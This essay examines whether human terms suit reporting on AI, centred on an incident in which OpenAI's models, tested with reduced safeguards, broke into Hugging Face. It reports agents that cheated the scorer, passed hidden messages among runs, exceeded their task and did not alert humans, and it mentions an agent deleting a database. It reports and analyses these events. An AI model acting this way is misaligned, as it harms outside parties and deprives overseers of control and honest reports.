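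In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport first described the swarm as a way of managing prompts in which one program hands parts of its job to others. He corrected this on September 1, after looking more closely at the independent report. OpenAI had started many hundreds of separate loops, each with its own task, and had not connected them. They became connected only because some left messages that others read.

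The number of runs helps to explain how this could start. Suppose that only one run in 10,000 would ever leave a message for the others. With 20,000 runs, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%

Once a message exists, it can enter the context of every run that finds it, so the behaviour stops being rare. At the height of the attack, over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board joined in.

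Newport also warns against reading the agents' intermediate text as a record of plotting, since such text is often an unfaithful account of how the model reached its output. This is a good reason not to infer an agent's motives from its text alone. But a message that another run reads becomes part of that run's input and can change what that run does, whether or not the message accurately describes the run that wrote it.

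### The case that human terms hide the company

Patel's essay quickly drew several different objections. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, called it "dangerously misleading". According to Axios' *Making sense of anthropomorphic AI*, he thinks agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope". The comparison usefully illustrates that persistence does not require feelings, but it explains little about this case. No programmer wrote code for attacking Hugging Face. The behaviour came from parameters set by training and from messages written by other runs, and reading every line of OpenAI's software would not have been enough to predict it.

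Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, was more concerned with precision. In a post that Hurley (2026) reproduces in *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI*, she asked safety researchers to drop "loaded language" such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide". She had good reason. The agents that recruited others for risky experiments often looked for runs that had little of their computing budget left, or that had already spoiled their chances by cheating. Some volunteers did have a large budget left, so the loss was not always trivial, but it was a loss of test results. Ending a run doesn't change the model's parameters, and OpenAI can immediately start another run from them. "Some agents ended their own attempts in order to get information for others" describes the surprising behaviour without implying that the agents died.

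The most important practical objection to "went rogue" is that it obscures responsibility. Salvaggio argues that the phrase presents AI as a "system from nowhere", a force without makers, and that we should first ask "what human decisions optimized the model to do that?" The phrase leaves out many decisions that OpenAI made. The company trained a model for persistence and rewarded some of its cheating. It reduced the safeguards, gave the model tasks it might never be able to solve, and offered no good way to give up. It left its monitoring switched off for these tests, and it kept testing after its staff had seen the first signs of trouble.

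Salvaggio overstates when he writes that OpenAI turned off "all" of the safety mechanisms, though his main point doesn't depend on this. OpenAI describes reduced safeguards, and the agents that refused to take part show that some of what the model had learned about acceptable conduct still had an effect.

Others see a pattern beyond this incident. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford on "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the operator and the customer can each blame somebody else. Olson adds that even calling these companies "labs" makes commercial businesses sound like scientific institutions. Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reports Seth's concern that such language could also persuade people that the systems are conscious and deserve legal rights.

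Archer and Suhendra reach a similar conclusion about responsibility, based on what models can do. They argue that a model cannot take responsibility for a plan because it cannot step back and question one. The agent that accepted an anonymous GO fits this argument better than the agents that declined, which produced text questioning the plan. But nobody could fine or dismiss those agents, so responsibility would rest with OpenAI even if Archer and Suhendra were wrong about what models can do.

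A company can still be blamed for a model that is called "rogue". Newspapers called Jérôme Kerviel a rogue trader, but in 2008 France's banking regulator still fined his bank, Société Générale, four million euros over the poor controls that had let him run up enormous losses. Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that if a group of overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without denying that the interns were human.

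Dry language can also hide a company's choices. Altman's "we had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models" contains no human term for the models, and it mentions neither the break-in nor any decision that led to it. The *Washington Post* headline to which Salvaggio objects, "OpenAI's models went rogue and hacked another company", tells readers more about who did what. Accountability depends on whether a report includes the decisions. A headline has room for about ten words, so the fair complaint against "went rogue" is that it takes up space that could have gone to "with safeguards reduced".

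### The case that human terms predict better

Goedecke, a software engineer, argues that human terms are better for predicting what AI agents do. In the breach, agents divided up the work, some directed others, some argued, and some helped others to their own detriment. He argues that anyone who expects agents to behave roughly like people can predict all of this "out of the box", while thinking of them as ordinary programs requires a new theory for each behavior. He cites Dennett's intentional stance in support, and does not claim that the agents are conscious.

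Two people in the industry warn against avoiding human terms. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, wrote that thinking of models as tools makes them seem "far more inert, passive, and dumb than they really are". An OpenAI researcher known online as Roon thinks that picturing "guys living in computers" will prepare people for the future better than avoiding such terms at all costs. Views differ within both companies. Kasirzadeh also works at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI's Altman insists that the technology is a tool.

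OpenAI's handling of the early signs gives Shevlin and Roon some support. OpenAI repaired the server, which is the natural response to a failure under heavy traffic. If the responders had thought of the models as people passing notes when they were supposed to be working separately, the natural response would have been to read the notes. But OpenAI has not explained the decision in these terms, and the responders did not know about the messages, so this only suggests how tool language could lead people to underestimate a danger.

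In an addendum to his essay, Patel defends his wording, saying he sees no value in "refusing to use the language of intention, motivation, and collaboration" when nothing else makes sense of the behaviour. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped Patel with his research, told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without such language. They are right about those three words, which all have a clear functional sense. Their argument does not cover "giddy", "delighted" or "brave", because the story would be just as easy to follow without them. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026) observes that "civilization" was compelling "because it was understandable". But Rao argues that such comparisons start from a real similarity and then add features nobody has observed, such as loyalty and a sense of passing time.

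Goedecke's claim about prediction holds for some parts of the breach but not others. "The agents believed that the scorer would check their methods" explains why they kept working for days after they had the right answers. A reader's comment under Newport's essay suggests that this explanation can be tested. Researchers could state in the context that only the answer counts and see whether the runs stop, a test that a description of the parameters would not have suggested.

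Human behaviour is a poor guide to why the agents stayed silent. According to Wijk and colleagues, many agents wrote that the activity was unethical, but none of these agents tried to alert a human. Patel jokes that the Mafia would envy such discipline. If each of 1,200 people had even a 1% chance of reporting the scheme, the chance that nobody would report it is about one in 170,000. People also differ, so a few in a group that size would be much more likely than the rest to speak up, whereas runs of one model do not differ in this way. If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of reporting, there is an 89% chance that all 1,200 stay silent, without any discipline or loyalty. Also, most people who doubted that a job was legal would not change their minds because a stranger posted GO.

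Goedecke's list of social behaviours also depends on how well the investigators could read the evidence. There was far too much text for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of it. They warn that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and may have made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

The intentional stance therefore works well for predicting what one run will do next, given its context, but it misleads us about what 1,200 runs will do together if it makes us imagine 1,200 people. For predicting their joint behavior, the number of models is more informative than the number of agents.

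### One sentence for both

Hurley's collection includes a post by Matthew Kenney, a critic of human terms, who wrote that "OpenAI built a system that hacked HF". This summary names the company and what happened, but it leaves out that OpenAI did not order the attack, which is the most important fact for anyone who runs such systems. "The models went rogue" conveys that the attack was unexpected but omits OpenAI's part in it.

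A single sentence can include both:

During a hacking test that OpenAI ran with reduced safeguards and without its usual monitoring, its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had told them to.

"Broke into" describes what the models' commands did when software ran them, without claiming that the models have feelings or a will. The sentence also lets readers decide how much blame OpenAI deserves. A headline could be "OpenAI test with reduced safeguards led to unplanned hack of startup", which is one word longer than DW's.

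A news story could include the rest: "Hundreds of runs were involved, nearly all of one internal model. Most were stuck on tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, and were looking for a way to make a cheated answer pass. In May, OpenAI's staff had seen agents exchanging messages without permission, and in June they received an alert, but the company continued testing."

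## The Associated Press rule against human terms, and the evidence for it

On September 23, 2026, the Associated Press posted on X that AI systems "do not think, feel, want or understand" and told journalists to avoid language that gives them human characteristics. The AP's Stylebook is the standard reference for American newsrooms. The post came less than four weeks after the quarrel over AI "civilizations" that Hurley documented. That summer, NPR had run an AP story under a headline about AI models "gone rogue".

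The post makes a claim about machines and gives an instruction about writing. The instruction is based on the premise that human terms mislead people. Researchers have tested this premise on readers since 2024 and have found little effect so far, but they have not tested the words people argue about most.

### What the AP tells journalists

The AP first gave this advice in August 2023, when it added guidance on AI and ten new terms to the Stylebook. In *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir writes that journalists should also avoid gendered pronouns for AI systems and remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims. Coverage should show how a tool works and how well, where people use it, whether any regulation applies to it, who makes money from it and which communities it may harm. Meir also lists common mistakes, such as quoting a company's claims about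 the power of its product without checking them.

According to Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, the advice that went with the 2026 statement was that journalists should explain what a system does, how well it does it, who built it and whom it could affect.

In practice the AP accepts some human terms. The May 2026 Stylebook has an entry for "AI agent", which Roush's *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (2026) summarises as a system designed to "act autonomously" for a person or institution. The AP allows the term and advises writers to explain what the particular agent does. In August, a Bluesky user asked the AP to ban "hallucinate", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, as "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly". PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that the agency seemed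 open to discussing the request but kept the word for the time being.

Taken literally, "hallucinate" is more misleading than "think", because it suggests that the model perceives things. The AP evidently tolerates it because readers know the word.

PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules* gives two examples that the language writer Mignon Fogarty uses to teach the rule. Writers should not give an AI a human name or write that it is excited to help. The first is harder to follow than the second when a company has already given its product a human name, such as Claude.

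### A claim about machines and a claim about reporting

The four verbs in the AP's statement need different evidence, though the AP denies them all with the same confidence. The agents that proved the Navier–Stokes result are a strong counterexample to the denial that models "think", in the functional sense of the word. "Want" is less clear, since OpenAI's models tried to pass by every available means in one setting and rarely did so in another. "Feel" mostly refers to experience, and nobody has a test that would settle whether a model has any. "Understand" can mean either using an idea correctly or grasping it consciously.

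In their review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) distinguish what a system observably does from claims about the capacities behind it, and they want evidence for each capacity.

The advice on reporting applies whether or not the human terms are accurate. Even if someone proved that a model understands contracts, the sentence "the AI understood the contract" would leave out how many clauses it got wrong, who checked its work and who pays for a mistake. Readers need those facts to decide whether to use the product.

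Reporters already apply a similar standard to people. A court reporter writes that the defendant said he panicked, because the reporter heard the statement but could not observe the panic. Readers don't take this to mean that defendants lack feelings. Editors also don't need a theory of animal minds to follow the Stylebook's rule on pronouns for animals, which reserves "he" and "she" for animals that have a name or whose sex is known.

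Other AP standards can help newsrooms avoid errors without defining what machines are. AP journalists must treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material, according to The Decoder's *Associated Press sets its standards for generative AI*. A July 2026 revision allows them to use AI for early research, translation and summaries, but a journalist must review everything it produces (MediaPost, *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines*, 2026). The AP wrote these standards for its own use of AI. If the newsrooms that covered Grok's "apology" had treated the post the same way, they would have looked for confirmation from xAI before printing that a repair was under way, and they would have found none.

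The AP could therefore drop the first sentence of its rule and lose very little. The rule might then read: "Report what the system did and how you know. Attribute any claim about its thoughts or feelings to whoever makes it."

### The objections and the defence

Alan Rozenshtein, who works at Anthropic, objected to the sentence about machines. According to Landymore, Rozenshtein doubted that a style book should make "such confident metaphysical pronouncements". He is right about "feel", because the AP states as fact something that philosophers still dispute. But his objection doesn't apply to the advice on reporting, and an editor could accept the objection and still delete "the chatbot felt guilty" from a story. Dean Ball's argument from the mathematics results also concerns the sentence about machines, but he objected to the advice as well, calling the desire to avoid human terms "a pathology".

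Henry Shevlin of Google DeepMind objected to the instruction, writing that people use mental words "without literal commitment" all the time. He noted that an AP film reviewer could write that Optimus Prime, the robot hero of *Transformers*, mourns and loves, while the AP thought readers needed protecting from "the computer understands". A style guide, he wrote, ought to distinguish "using words from believing things".

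The film review is a poor comparison because everyone who reads it knows that Optimus Prime is a character. Readers of a story about a medical chatbot may well be unsure how literally to take "understands", and some of them will use their interpretation to decide whether to trust the chatbot's advice. In *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI*, the journalist James Ball (2026) quotes a similar point from Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School. She considers human metaphors normal for cars and ships, but thinks people have to suppress the habit when a thing gets "too close to actually being human".

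Shevlin's more general point still holds. A driver who says that the car doesn't want to start isn't claiming that the car has desires. Experiments could test whether newspaper readers take "the model wants" just as loosely, but the AP's post cites none.

Ball, Rozenshtein and Shevlin all work for companies that sell these systems. The best-developed defence of the rule comes from the press, in Anika Collier Navaroli's October 22 column for Columbia Journalism Review. She describes a child in her family who got an iPad onto a hotel's wireless network. The child had learned on an earlier holiday that the password was a surname and a room number. Navaroli asks whether this agent had escaped containment or attained superintelligence, and answers that it was a child with "good pattern-recognition skills and a ton of motivation".

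The story fairly mocks inflated words such as "superintelligence", but it works less well against ordinary mental verbs. The child knew the password and wanted to play *Roblox*, and those two verbs explain the whole episode. If a coding agent found a password in the same way, a reporter would have to explain what information it used and what result it was working towards. "Motivation" would be a more doubtful word for this than "knew".

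Navaroli's main concern is accountability. She argues that companies escape blame for flaws that people designed into their products by presenting those products as human-like, and that journalists make this worse when they borrow the companies' language. The word "rogue", however, came from headline writers, not OpenAI. Navaroli advises journalists to consult experts, including colleagues with degrees in statistics or computer science. The writers she recommends, such as Salvaggio and the linguist Emily Bender, criticize human terms, so a reporter would do well to also consult someone who defends such terms.

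Chad Davis supports the rule for a different reason in *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a column for the trade magazine *Editor and Publisher*. He argues that attributing intentions and emotions to machines can exaggerate the threat they pose, and he worries that readers will fear them too much. Like Navaroli's worry that readers will blame the company too little, this is a prediction about how readers will react.

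### Experiments that changed only the description

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, ran what they believed was the first study of how human terms in a product description affect trust. They invented 16 AI products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two short descriptions of each product, one with human terms and one without. The human terms portrayed the product as knowing or deciding things, acting by itself, having neurons, or talking with its user. Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs, with one product in each pair described in human terms and the other in plain ones. Some participants chose which product they would trust more for themselves, some chose which would give its users better results, and some answered both questions.

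On the question about their own trust, participants chose the product in human terms 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51.0% against 49.0%. If we treat the choices as independent, the 95% range for the true share is

0.510 ± 1.96 × √(0.25 / 4985) = 0.510 ± 0.014

or roughly 49.6% to 52.4%. Any average preference for human terms in this setting must be small.

Preferences varied by product. For recommendation systems and for personal assistants, participants chose the version in human terms about 56% of the time. For drones, they chose it only 43% of the time in the first round and about half the time in the second. Inie and colleagues had swapped the kinds of human terms between the two rounds. Participants still preferred human terms for recommendation systems and assistants after the swap, which suggests that the type of product mattered more than the type of word.

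Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Eight pairs, two questions and two rounds make 32 comparisons. Five were significant at the usual 5% threshold, but one or two would be expected to look significant even if wording never mattered. The participants' comments also suggest that the product affected their choices. One wrote, "I would trust AI more to transport goods than people", and others said that they distrusted both products and had picked the lesser of two evils.

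Bender co-wrote the study, so the result cannot be put down to a wish to defend human terms. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, still urge writers to replace such terms. One could fairly object that the experiment asked people only to imagine trusting a product they had read about for half a minute, not to rely on it.

Dorsch and Deroy's *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024; journal version 2025) used a much stronger human term. The researchers gave one group a definition of "trustworthy" AI as AI that does the right thing "for the right ethical reasons", and the other a definition of "reliable" AI. Participants then had to pick out the statements that matched their definition, so they could hardly miss the difference. According to the summary by Hou, Hao and colleagues in *Does Anthropomorphic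 Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), the label did not change participants' judgements of the products overall. They add that such effects may depend on the technology, the wording and the question asked.

### Eight pages in two versions

Hou and colleagues ran the most thorough experiment so far. They took excerpts from published articles, some about language models and some about recommendation systems, and edited each set into two versions of seven or eight pages. One version states that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", where the other has "the mechanisms behind them". American participants answered questions about AI, read one version, and answered again. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people.

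A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Hou and colleagues included this "Doomsday" text to check that a single reading session could change anyone's opinion.

For the main comparison, they took the average change in opinion among readers of the human terms and subtracted the average change among readers of the plain version. They judged the result with a Bayes factor, which is the same kind of ratio that measures the strength of a chatbot's confession:

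BF = P(data | wording has no effect) / P(data | wording has an effect)

A factor of 3 is the conventional threshold for moderate evidence, and would lead someone who started with even odds to put the chance of no effect at 75%. When the researchers combined both technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the thirteenth, which was about how well AI will compare with human teachers.

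| Opinion measured | Human terms, both technologies | Human terms, language models only | Doomsday text |
|---|---|---|---|
| How responsible the developer is for harm | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| How responsible the AI itself is | No effect | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Whether people may lose control of AI | No effect | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| How far testing makes AI safe | No effect | No effect | Less confidence |
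| Whether AI is good for society | No effect | No effect | More negative |

"No effect" in the table means the evidence favours no effect or one too small to matter. Participants also described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot, before and after reading. Those who had read about language models in human terms did not use more such terms than those who had read the plain version. The Bayes factor for this was about 18, which would raise a 50% probability to about 95%.

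These results count against Davis's fear that human terms frighten people, and they give some support to Shevlin. But the evidence on responsibility is weaker than it looks. The Doomsday text changed people's answers about safety testing and society, so those questions can detect a change. It did not change their answers about responsibility, so nobody knows whether the responsibility questions can detect one. The responsibility questions were also about situations that were not in the articles, such as a restaurant chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours.

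The plain version of the text on recommendation systems replaced "smart engines" that influence what people buy with companies that use algorithms to do so. Critics of human terms recommend naming companies in this way, but the change did not make readers hold developers more responsible.

The texts were also neutral explanations that described systems as thinking, deciding and behaving. None described a model blackmailing an engineer or going rogue, so the studies did not test the effect of those words. An experiment that did would give two groups the same facts about the Hugging Face breach, one under "OpenAI's models went rogue" and the other under "OpenAI test with reduced safeguards led to unplanned hack of startup", then ask both groups who was to blame and what should happen next.

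The study could also miss small effects. With groups of about 360 people, the difference between groups on a yes-or-no question that divided readers evenly would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The before-and-after design reduces that margin, but the study would still miss a shift of one point, which is 100,000 people among ten million readers. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure over months might have an effect that one session did not.

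### Chatbots that sound human

Supporters of the rule often cite a separate body of research on machines that present themselves as human. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) combines the two subjects, warning that human-like "framing and design" can increase reliance on AI. The evidence is much better for design than for framing. Realistic voices, named personas and emotional language can make people trust a system more, according to Brookings. In an experiment by Vollmer and colleagues, which Inie and colleagues describe, children aged seven to nine tended to repeat wrong answers when a group of robots all gave the same one.

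Those children met the robots, whereas newspaper readers only read a description. Freire and colleagues suggest how a description alone might affect readers. In "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", the verb grammatically casts ChatGPT as a speaker, and readers may assume it has the intentions that speakers usually have. But the researchers grant that grammar may only strengthen an impression that comes from another source.

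People who use chatbots every day most likely get that impression from the chatbot itself. Even if the AP changes the verbs in its news stories, the chatbot will still write "I" and "I'm happy to help". Bryson told James Ball that this is hard to avoid because so much of the training text is in the first person.

### Human terms in the news and in research papers

The press may use strongly human terms for AI less often than its critics think. Digital Journal reports that an Iowa State University study found news writers rarely use such terms, and that the mental verbs they apply to AI vary considerably in strength. For example, "AI needs more data" only describes a requirement, while "AI knows what you want" suggests that AI has a mind. A few conspicuous headlines can still shape public debate, even though they would barely affect an overall count.

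Researchers have less of an excuse, since they know how the systems work. Ibrahim and Cheng measured how often human terms appear in the abstracts of computer science papers. Their program hides the name of the system in a sentence and has a small language model, RoBERTa, estimate which pronoun would fit the gap:

A = log(P("he" or "she") / P("it"))

For the sentence "The model explains its answer", A is log 2, or about 0.69, if RoBERTa gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 6% and "it" a probability of 3%. A sentence counts as human-like if its score is above zero, and an abstract counts if it contains at least one such sentence.

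Among 158,847 papers from 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 34% to 40%. Among papers on language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%. In an older collection of papers on language technology, it rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Papers on interpretability, ethics and dialogue had the highest rates, and papers on subjects such as syntax had the lowest.

The upward trend is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves. The paper's graph for 2023 and 2024 has a scale from 12% to 30%, which does not fit the percentages in its text. The paper also counts an abstract as human-like if just one sentence is, which makes the shares look large. If each abstract had six sentences about a model and only 8% of such sentences were human-like, about 40% of abstracts would count.

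Part of the rise may come from RoBERTa's training text rather than from how researchers choose their words. That text was written before 2020, when explaining, translating and answering questions were mostly things that people did, so a paper that accurately reports that a model translates a sentence may score as human-like. Ibrahim and Cheng found that the high-scoring verbs included many that are common in papers on language models.

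They care less about the words than about five assumptions that they think the words carry into research.

| Stage of work | Assumption | An alternative they suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Methods that suit people also suit models | Feeding in text as bytes instead of readable pieces |
| Making models safe and helpful | A model should reason about human values | Borrowing methods from control engineering, which need no moral concepts |
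| Testing | Tests made for people also measure models | Tests built around exchanges with users and problems peculiar to models |
| Explaining behaviour | Human-like output calls for human judgements, such as "deception" | Describing the output without inferring an intention |
| Everyday use | People deal with models as they deal with each other | Structured forms for input in place of conversation |

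Such an assumption might delay research. For example, Ibrahim and Cheng argue that researchers were slow to try models that read bytes, the numbers a computer uses to store each character, because cutting text into word-like pieces feels natural to people. A tokenizer may store "carrot" as one token but cut the misspelling "carrrot" into several unrelated pieces, so one extra letter gives the model quite different input. Tokenizers also cut some languages into many more pieces than others. A model that reads bytes receives the misspelled word as the same sequence with one more "r". Ibrahim and Cheng report promising results for such models.

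That history is doubtful. The most common kind of tokenizer builds its vocabulary by repeatedly joining the symbols that most often occur side by side, a technique engineers took from data compression. It shortens the input, which saves computation, so engineers had enough reason to use it without any comparison to human readers. The example still shows that a better design may look nothing like human reading.

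Ibrahim and Cheng also do not test the connection between the words and the assumptions. A test would compare papers that use human terms with similar papers that avoid them, to see in which group researchers more often overlook the alternatives. Their conclusion is moderate, since they want researchers to use other approaches alongside the human analogy, not in place of it.

### Human terms and legal responsibility

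Brookings makes the most serious accusation against human terms: that they blur who is responsible for harm. Some legislation describes tools that "make" consequential decisions, but Brookings argues that people select the training data, set the objective and thresholds, and choose where to use the output. It wants laws to reserve "decide" for the person or institution whose act has legal effect, and to describe software with verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify".

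The argument is plausible, but Brookings gives no case in which a human term changed who was liable. It also mentions that many American states already have laws specifying who must test these systems, monitor them and disclose their use.

Air Canada made the clearest attempt to use a machine's supposed independence as a defence. In the case over its chatbot's refund advice, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. European data protection law refers to decisions "based solely on automated processing". It also gives people rights against such decisions and specifies which organisation must respect those rights, so the word "decision" has not freed anyone from responsibility.

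Coverage of Grok and Bing gives better examples of human terms diverting the press. James Ball traces how Grok's "apology" became a company statement as it spread. A line under a headline in *The Guardian* read "xAI says it is working to improve systems", but xAI had not said this. Parker Molloy, in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, recalls the week in 2023 when reporters discussed the feelings of "Sydney", Microsoft's Bing chatbot, although they could have asked Microsoft why it had released a product that was not ready. Molloy does not count how many stories included that question. The headlines about Grok's remorse did not protect xAI from the class action that followed within weeks.

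A lawsuit against Google shows that a human term can also help plaintiffs. The publishers Hachette and Cengage accuse Google of training its Gemini model on their books without permission. Their complaint quotes a reply in which Gemini "confirmed" that its details about N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season* came from its training data. As James Ball explains, a model keeps no list of the books it learned from and could easily produce the same sentence about a book it never processed. The publishers' lawyers answered that their case rests on long passages that Gemini reproduced word for word, which are far better evidence. They added that they looked forward to hearing Google argue that its product's statements about itself have no legal significance.

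Brookings makes a stronger case about drafting than about blame. If a law states that "AI verifies identity", a traveller who is wrongly turned away can't tell from it whom to complain to. The law can instead specify the contractor that runs the face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the accuracy the program must reach. Similarly, a public body that orders a system that can "see an apple" will struggle to reject a faulty system. If the contract specifies the lighting, the minimum success rate and the errors allowed, an inspector can test the system with a box of apples.

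## A vocabulary for describing what a model did

AI researchers were naming programs after human abilities long before language models existed. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), Drew McDermott complained that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND and GOAL. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic is a name that reminds a programmer what a piece of code is for.

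In ordinary programming, naming a routine after what it does is good practice. A routine called SORT sorts lists, and anyone can check that it does. McDermott objected to using such names when nobody yet knew how to write a program that did what the name described. He wrote that a researcher who calls his main loop UNDERSTAND "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself", a passage that *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes with approval. His remedy was to call the loop G0034 and then try to convince somebody that G0034 does part of what understanding involves. A name that describes the code's structure, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER, would also do. He also called it "dumb" that Conniver, a programming language he had helped to design, used the name "contexts" for what were really multiple databases.

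His test also works on sentences about language models. A writer can replace the human verb with G0034 and ask whether the evidence justifies restoring the verb. Lindsey and colleagues' label "rabbit" was a guess until they suppressed the feature and the rhyme changed, which was a good reason to keep the name. In "Replit's agent panicked and deleted the database", the evidence justifies restoring "deleted", because the database was gone. No observation supports "panicked" over "misread its instructions".

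### Eight kinds of human wording

Inie, Zukerman and Bender turned McDermott's complaint into a classification. Their 2026 paper in the journal *First Monday* covers scientific texts, news articles and company blogs. Glessmer's *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026) on "De-anthropomorphizing 'AI'"* (2026) summarises the paper's eight categories and suggested replacements.

| Category | Examples | Suggested replacement |
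|---|---|---|
| Cognizer | "intelligent", "learns", "believes" | "Artificial intelligence" becomes "probabilistic automation" |
| Products of cognition | "skills", "shows bias" | "Shows bias" becomes "reflects bias" |
| Emotion | "struggles", "cares" | None, since writers should leave these words out |
| Communication | "answers", "explains" | "Answer" becomes "output" |
| Agent | "helps", "facilitates" | "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT" |
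| Human role | "tutor", "assistant" | A description of a tool that people use |
| Names and pronouns | "Who's right?" | "Is the machine output correct?" |
| Biological metaphor | "sees", "consumes data" | "Data is used in setting model weights" |

The list helps writers notice human terms they might otherwise miss. Bender and Inie point out that saying someone had to "coax" ChatGPT into an answer describes it as reluctant. The list helps less in deciding which words to keep, because it sorts them by the human faculty they refer to and not by the evidence for them. It groups "think", "reason" and "plan" as cognizer words, though only "plan" is supported by experiments on a model's layers. It counts both "Grok answered" and "Grok apologised" as communication, but only the second misled anyone about xAI's position.

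### What the substitutes gain and lose

"Automatic transcription" is clearer than "speech recognition" because it describes what the customer gets, and "image labeling" is clearer than "image recognition" for the same reason. Bender and Inie admit that other replacements are clunky or longer, but they consider the extra effort worthwhile.

A few of the suggested phrases lose information or add a new claim. "ChatGPT assisted students" means that the students benefited, while "the students used ChatGPT" would be true even if their marks fell. "Reflects bias" suggests that the bias came from the training text, but post-training can introduce bias too. "Data is used in setting model weights" leaves out who used the data, even though the scheme is meant to put people back into the sentence. "The company used the data to set the model's weights" would include them.

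Replacing "goal" with "success condition" is the most useful of the proposals, because a success condition is written down and others can look it up. In the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, the exercise was to use one particular flaw, but a run passed if the scoring program received the right hidden text. A reader can't tell from "the agents pursued their goal" whether they were pursuing the exercise or the success condition, and most of them met the success condition by abandoning the exercise. But some runs gave up their own chance of passing to get information for others. No success condition covers that behaviour, so a writer still needs a word like "aim" for what those runs were working towards.

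Bender and Inie also prefer "good for" to "good at", because "good at" suggests that a model has skills. Downes (2026) finds the difference small, and doubts that people who use human terms for pets, appliances or the weather commit themselves to any theory about them. The difference does matter sometimes, though not always in favour of "good for". "Good for" suits a buyer, whose purpose decides what counts as good, but a model can also do well at something nobody wants from it. OpenAI's models proved good at breaking into another company's servers, and people who could only say "good for" could not have warned anyone of that ability beforehand.

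Bender and Inie propose replacing "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator", which they like partly for its "suitably gross acronym", PUSM. Unlike "agent", the phrase makes clear that the system operates other software. However, "unverified" is a finding about a particular system, and it fits badly where Lean has checked every step of an agent's proof. "Manipulator" is also as human a term as "agent", and more insulting. Bender and Inie say they are open to better ideas. The AP's advice to keep the term and explain the particular agent is more practical. "A language model that can read and send the company's email" is longer, but it lets readers see what might go wrong.

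Bender and Inie replace "hallucination" with "undesirable output". That phrase also covers rude replies, broken code and accurate instructions for making a poison, and it leaves out the fact the reader most needs, that the statement is false. Whether an output is undesirable also depends on the user, since a novelist may want an invented court case. They chose the phrase because they see no fundamental difference between good and bad output "on the system side". Assessing that view requires knowing how models produce false statements.

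### Why models produce fluent falsehoods

In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, who works at OpenAI, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) opens with this example. It defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood and traces hallucinations to both stages of training.

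Kalai and colleagues start with a simpler task, telling true statements from false ones. Their test has equal numbers of true statements and random false ones, and any language model can be tested by counting a statement as accepted when the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that after the first stage of training, a model's error rate when generating text will be at least roughly twice its error rate on this test. A model rarely misspells words because spelling follows patterns, which it can learn to use to tell good spelling from bad. Birthdays follow no pattern, so for people whose birthdays never appeared in the training text, the model can do no better than chance on the test, and nearly all the dates it generates for them will be wrong.

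How often this happens depends on how many facts appear only once in the training text. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds, and 20 of them are the only ones of their species on the list, then about one in five of the next birds will probably belong to a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the training examples about birthdays give a birthday found nowhere else, about 20% of later questions will probably concern people who are missing from the text altogether. Since such questions usually get a date in the training text, the model usually produces a date. For birthdays, which have 364 wrong answers each, the theorem is

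error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, and N is the number of examples. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, which leaves 18% − δ. The term δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the training text. The first stage of training keeps δ small because such differences raise the loss. A model that always outputs "I don't know" makes no errors, but its δ is large. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable. The theorem covers models before post-training, which could in principle teach a model to leave such questions unanswered.

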